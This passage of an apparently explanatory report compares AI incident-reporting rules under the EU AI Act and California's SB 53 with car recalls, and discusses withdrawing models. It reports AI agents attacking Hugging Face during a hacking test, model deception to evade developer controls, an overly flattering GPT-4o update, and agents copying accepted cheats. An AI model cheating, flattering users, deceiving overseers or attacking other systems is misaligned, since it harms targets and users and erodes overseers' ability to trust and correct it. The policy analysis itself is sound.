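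| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Authorities in the country where the incident happened | As soon as a causal link seems likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay |

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

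The crash order is easier to apply because its tests are mostly physical, such as whether an airbag deployed. SB 53 requires more judgment, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. The law covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model and loss of control over one count only if somebody dies or is hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of these three appears to fit the attack.

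The remaining reportable incident is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. Developers must report it only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a test of their hacking skills, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that test was designed to provoke deception. An attack by about 700 agents on another company might therefore not require a report.

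activeMind.legal's *Article 73* gives the wording of the European rule for high-risk systems. That category covers specified uses, such as hiring, so a general office agent may fall outside it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists a start date of August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The duty for general-purpose models is separate, and the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not explain it, Latham & Watkins notes. A voluntary code fills in some detail by committing developers to track, document, report and correct serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

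NHTSA publishes most of its crash data, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and instead provides for an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. NHTSA also learned of Waymo's school-bus problem from the press, but passers-by can film a car, while usually only the companies involved can see an agent's logs. This makes SB 53's whistleblower protections more important.

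The Hugging Face attack became public because its target disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. Outside groups then investigated, which Redwood Research called an excellent precedent. The precedent is promising, but METR (2026) describes serious limits. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data, OpenAI redacted some of the numbers, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

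### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it as quickly as Waymo can restrict its fleet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. But customers may resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, so many users complained that it soon restored the model for paying customers.

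Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its past actions. Payments it made have still gone through, and any cheats remain in shared records, where other agents can copy them. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company would therefore have to replace the agent that cheated first, clear the shared records, and restart the other agents.

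None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Developers can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it. They may not know who has the old one, whereas a carmaker can usually trace the owners of a recalled car.

The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, according to Faisal. The two worst models were closed, so openness doesn't explain cheating. But Google can replace Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyone who uses it, while a downloaded model will keep cheating for as long as somebody runs it. Open weights do have one safety advantage, which is that a hospital that has tested its own copy can keep using that exact version without the risk of a developer's update introducing a new fault.
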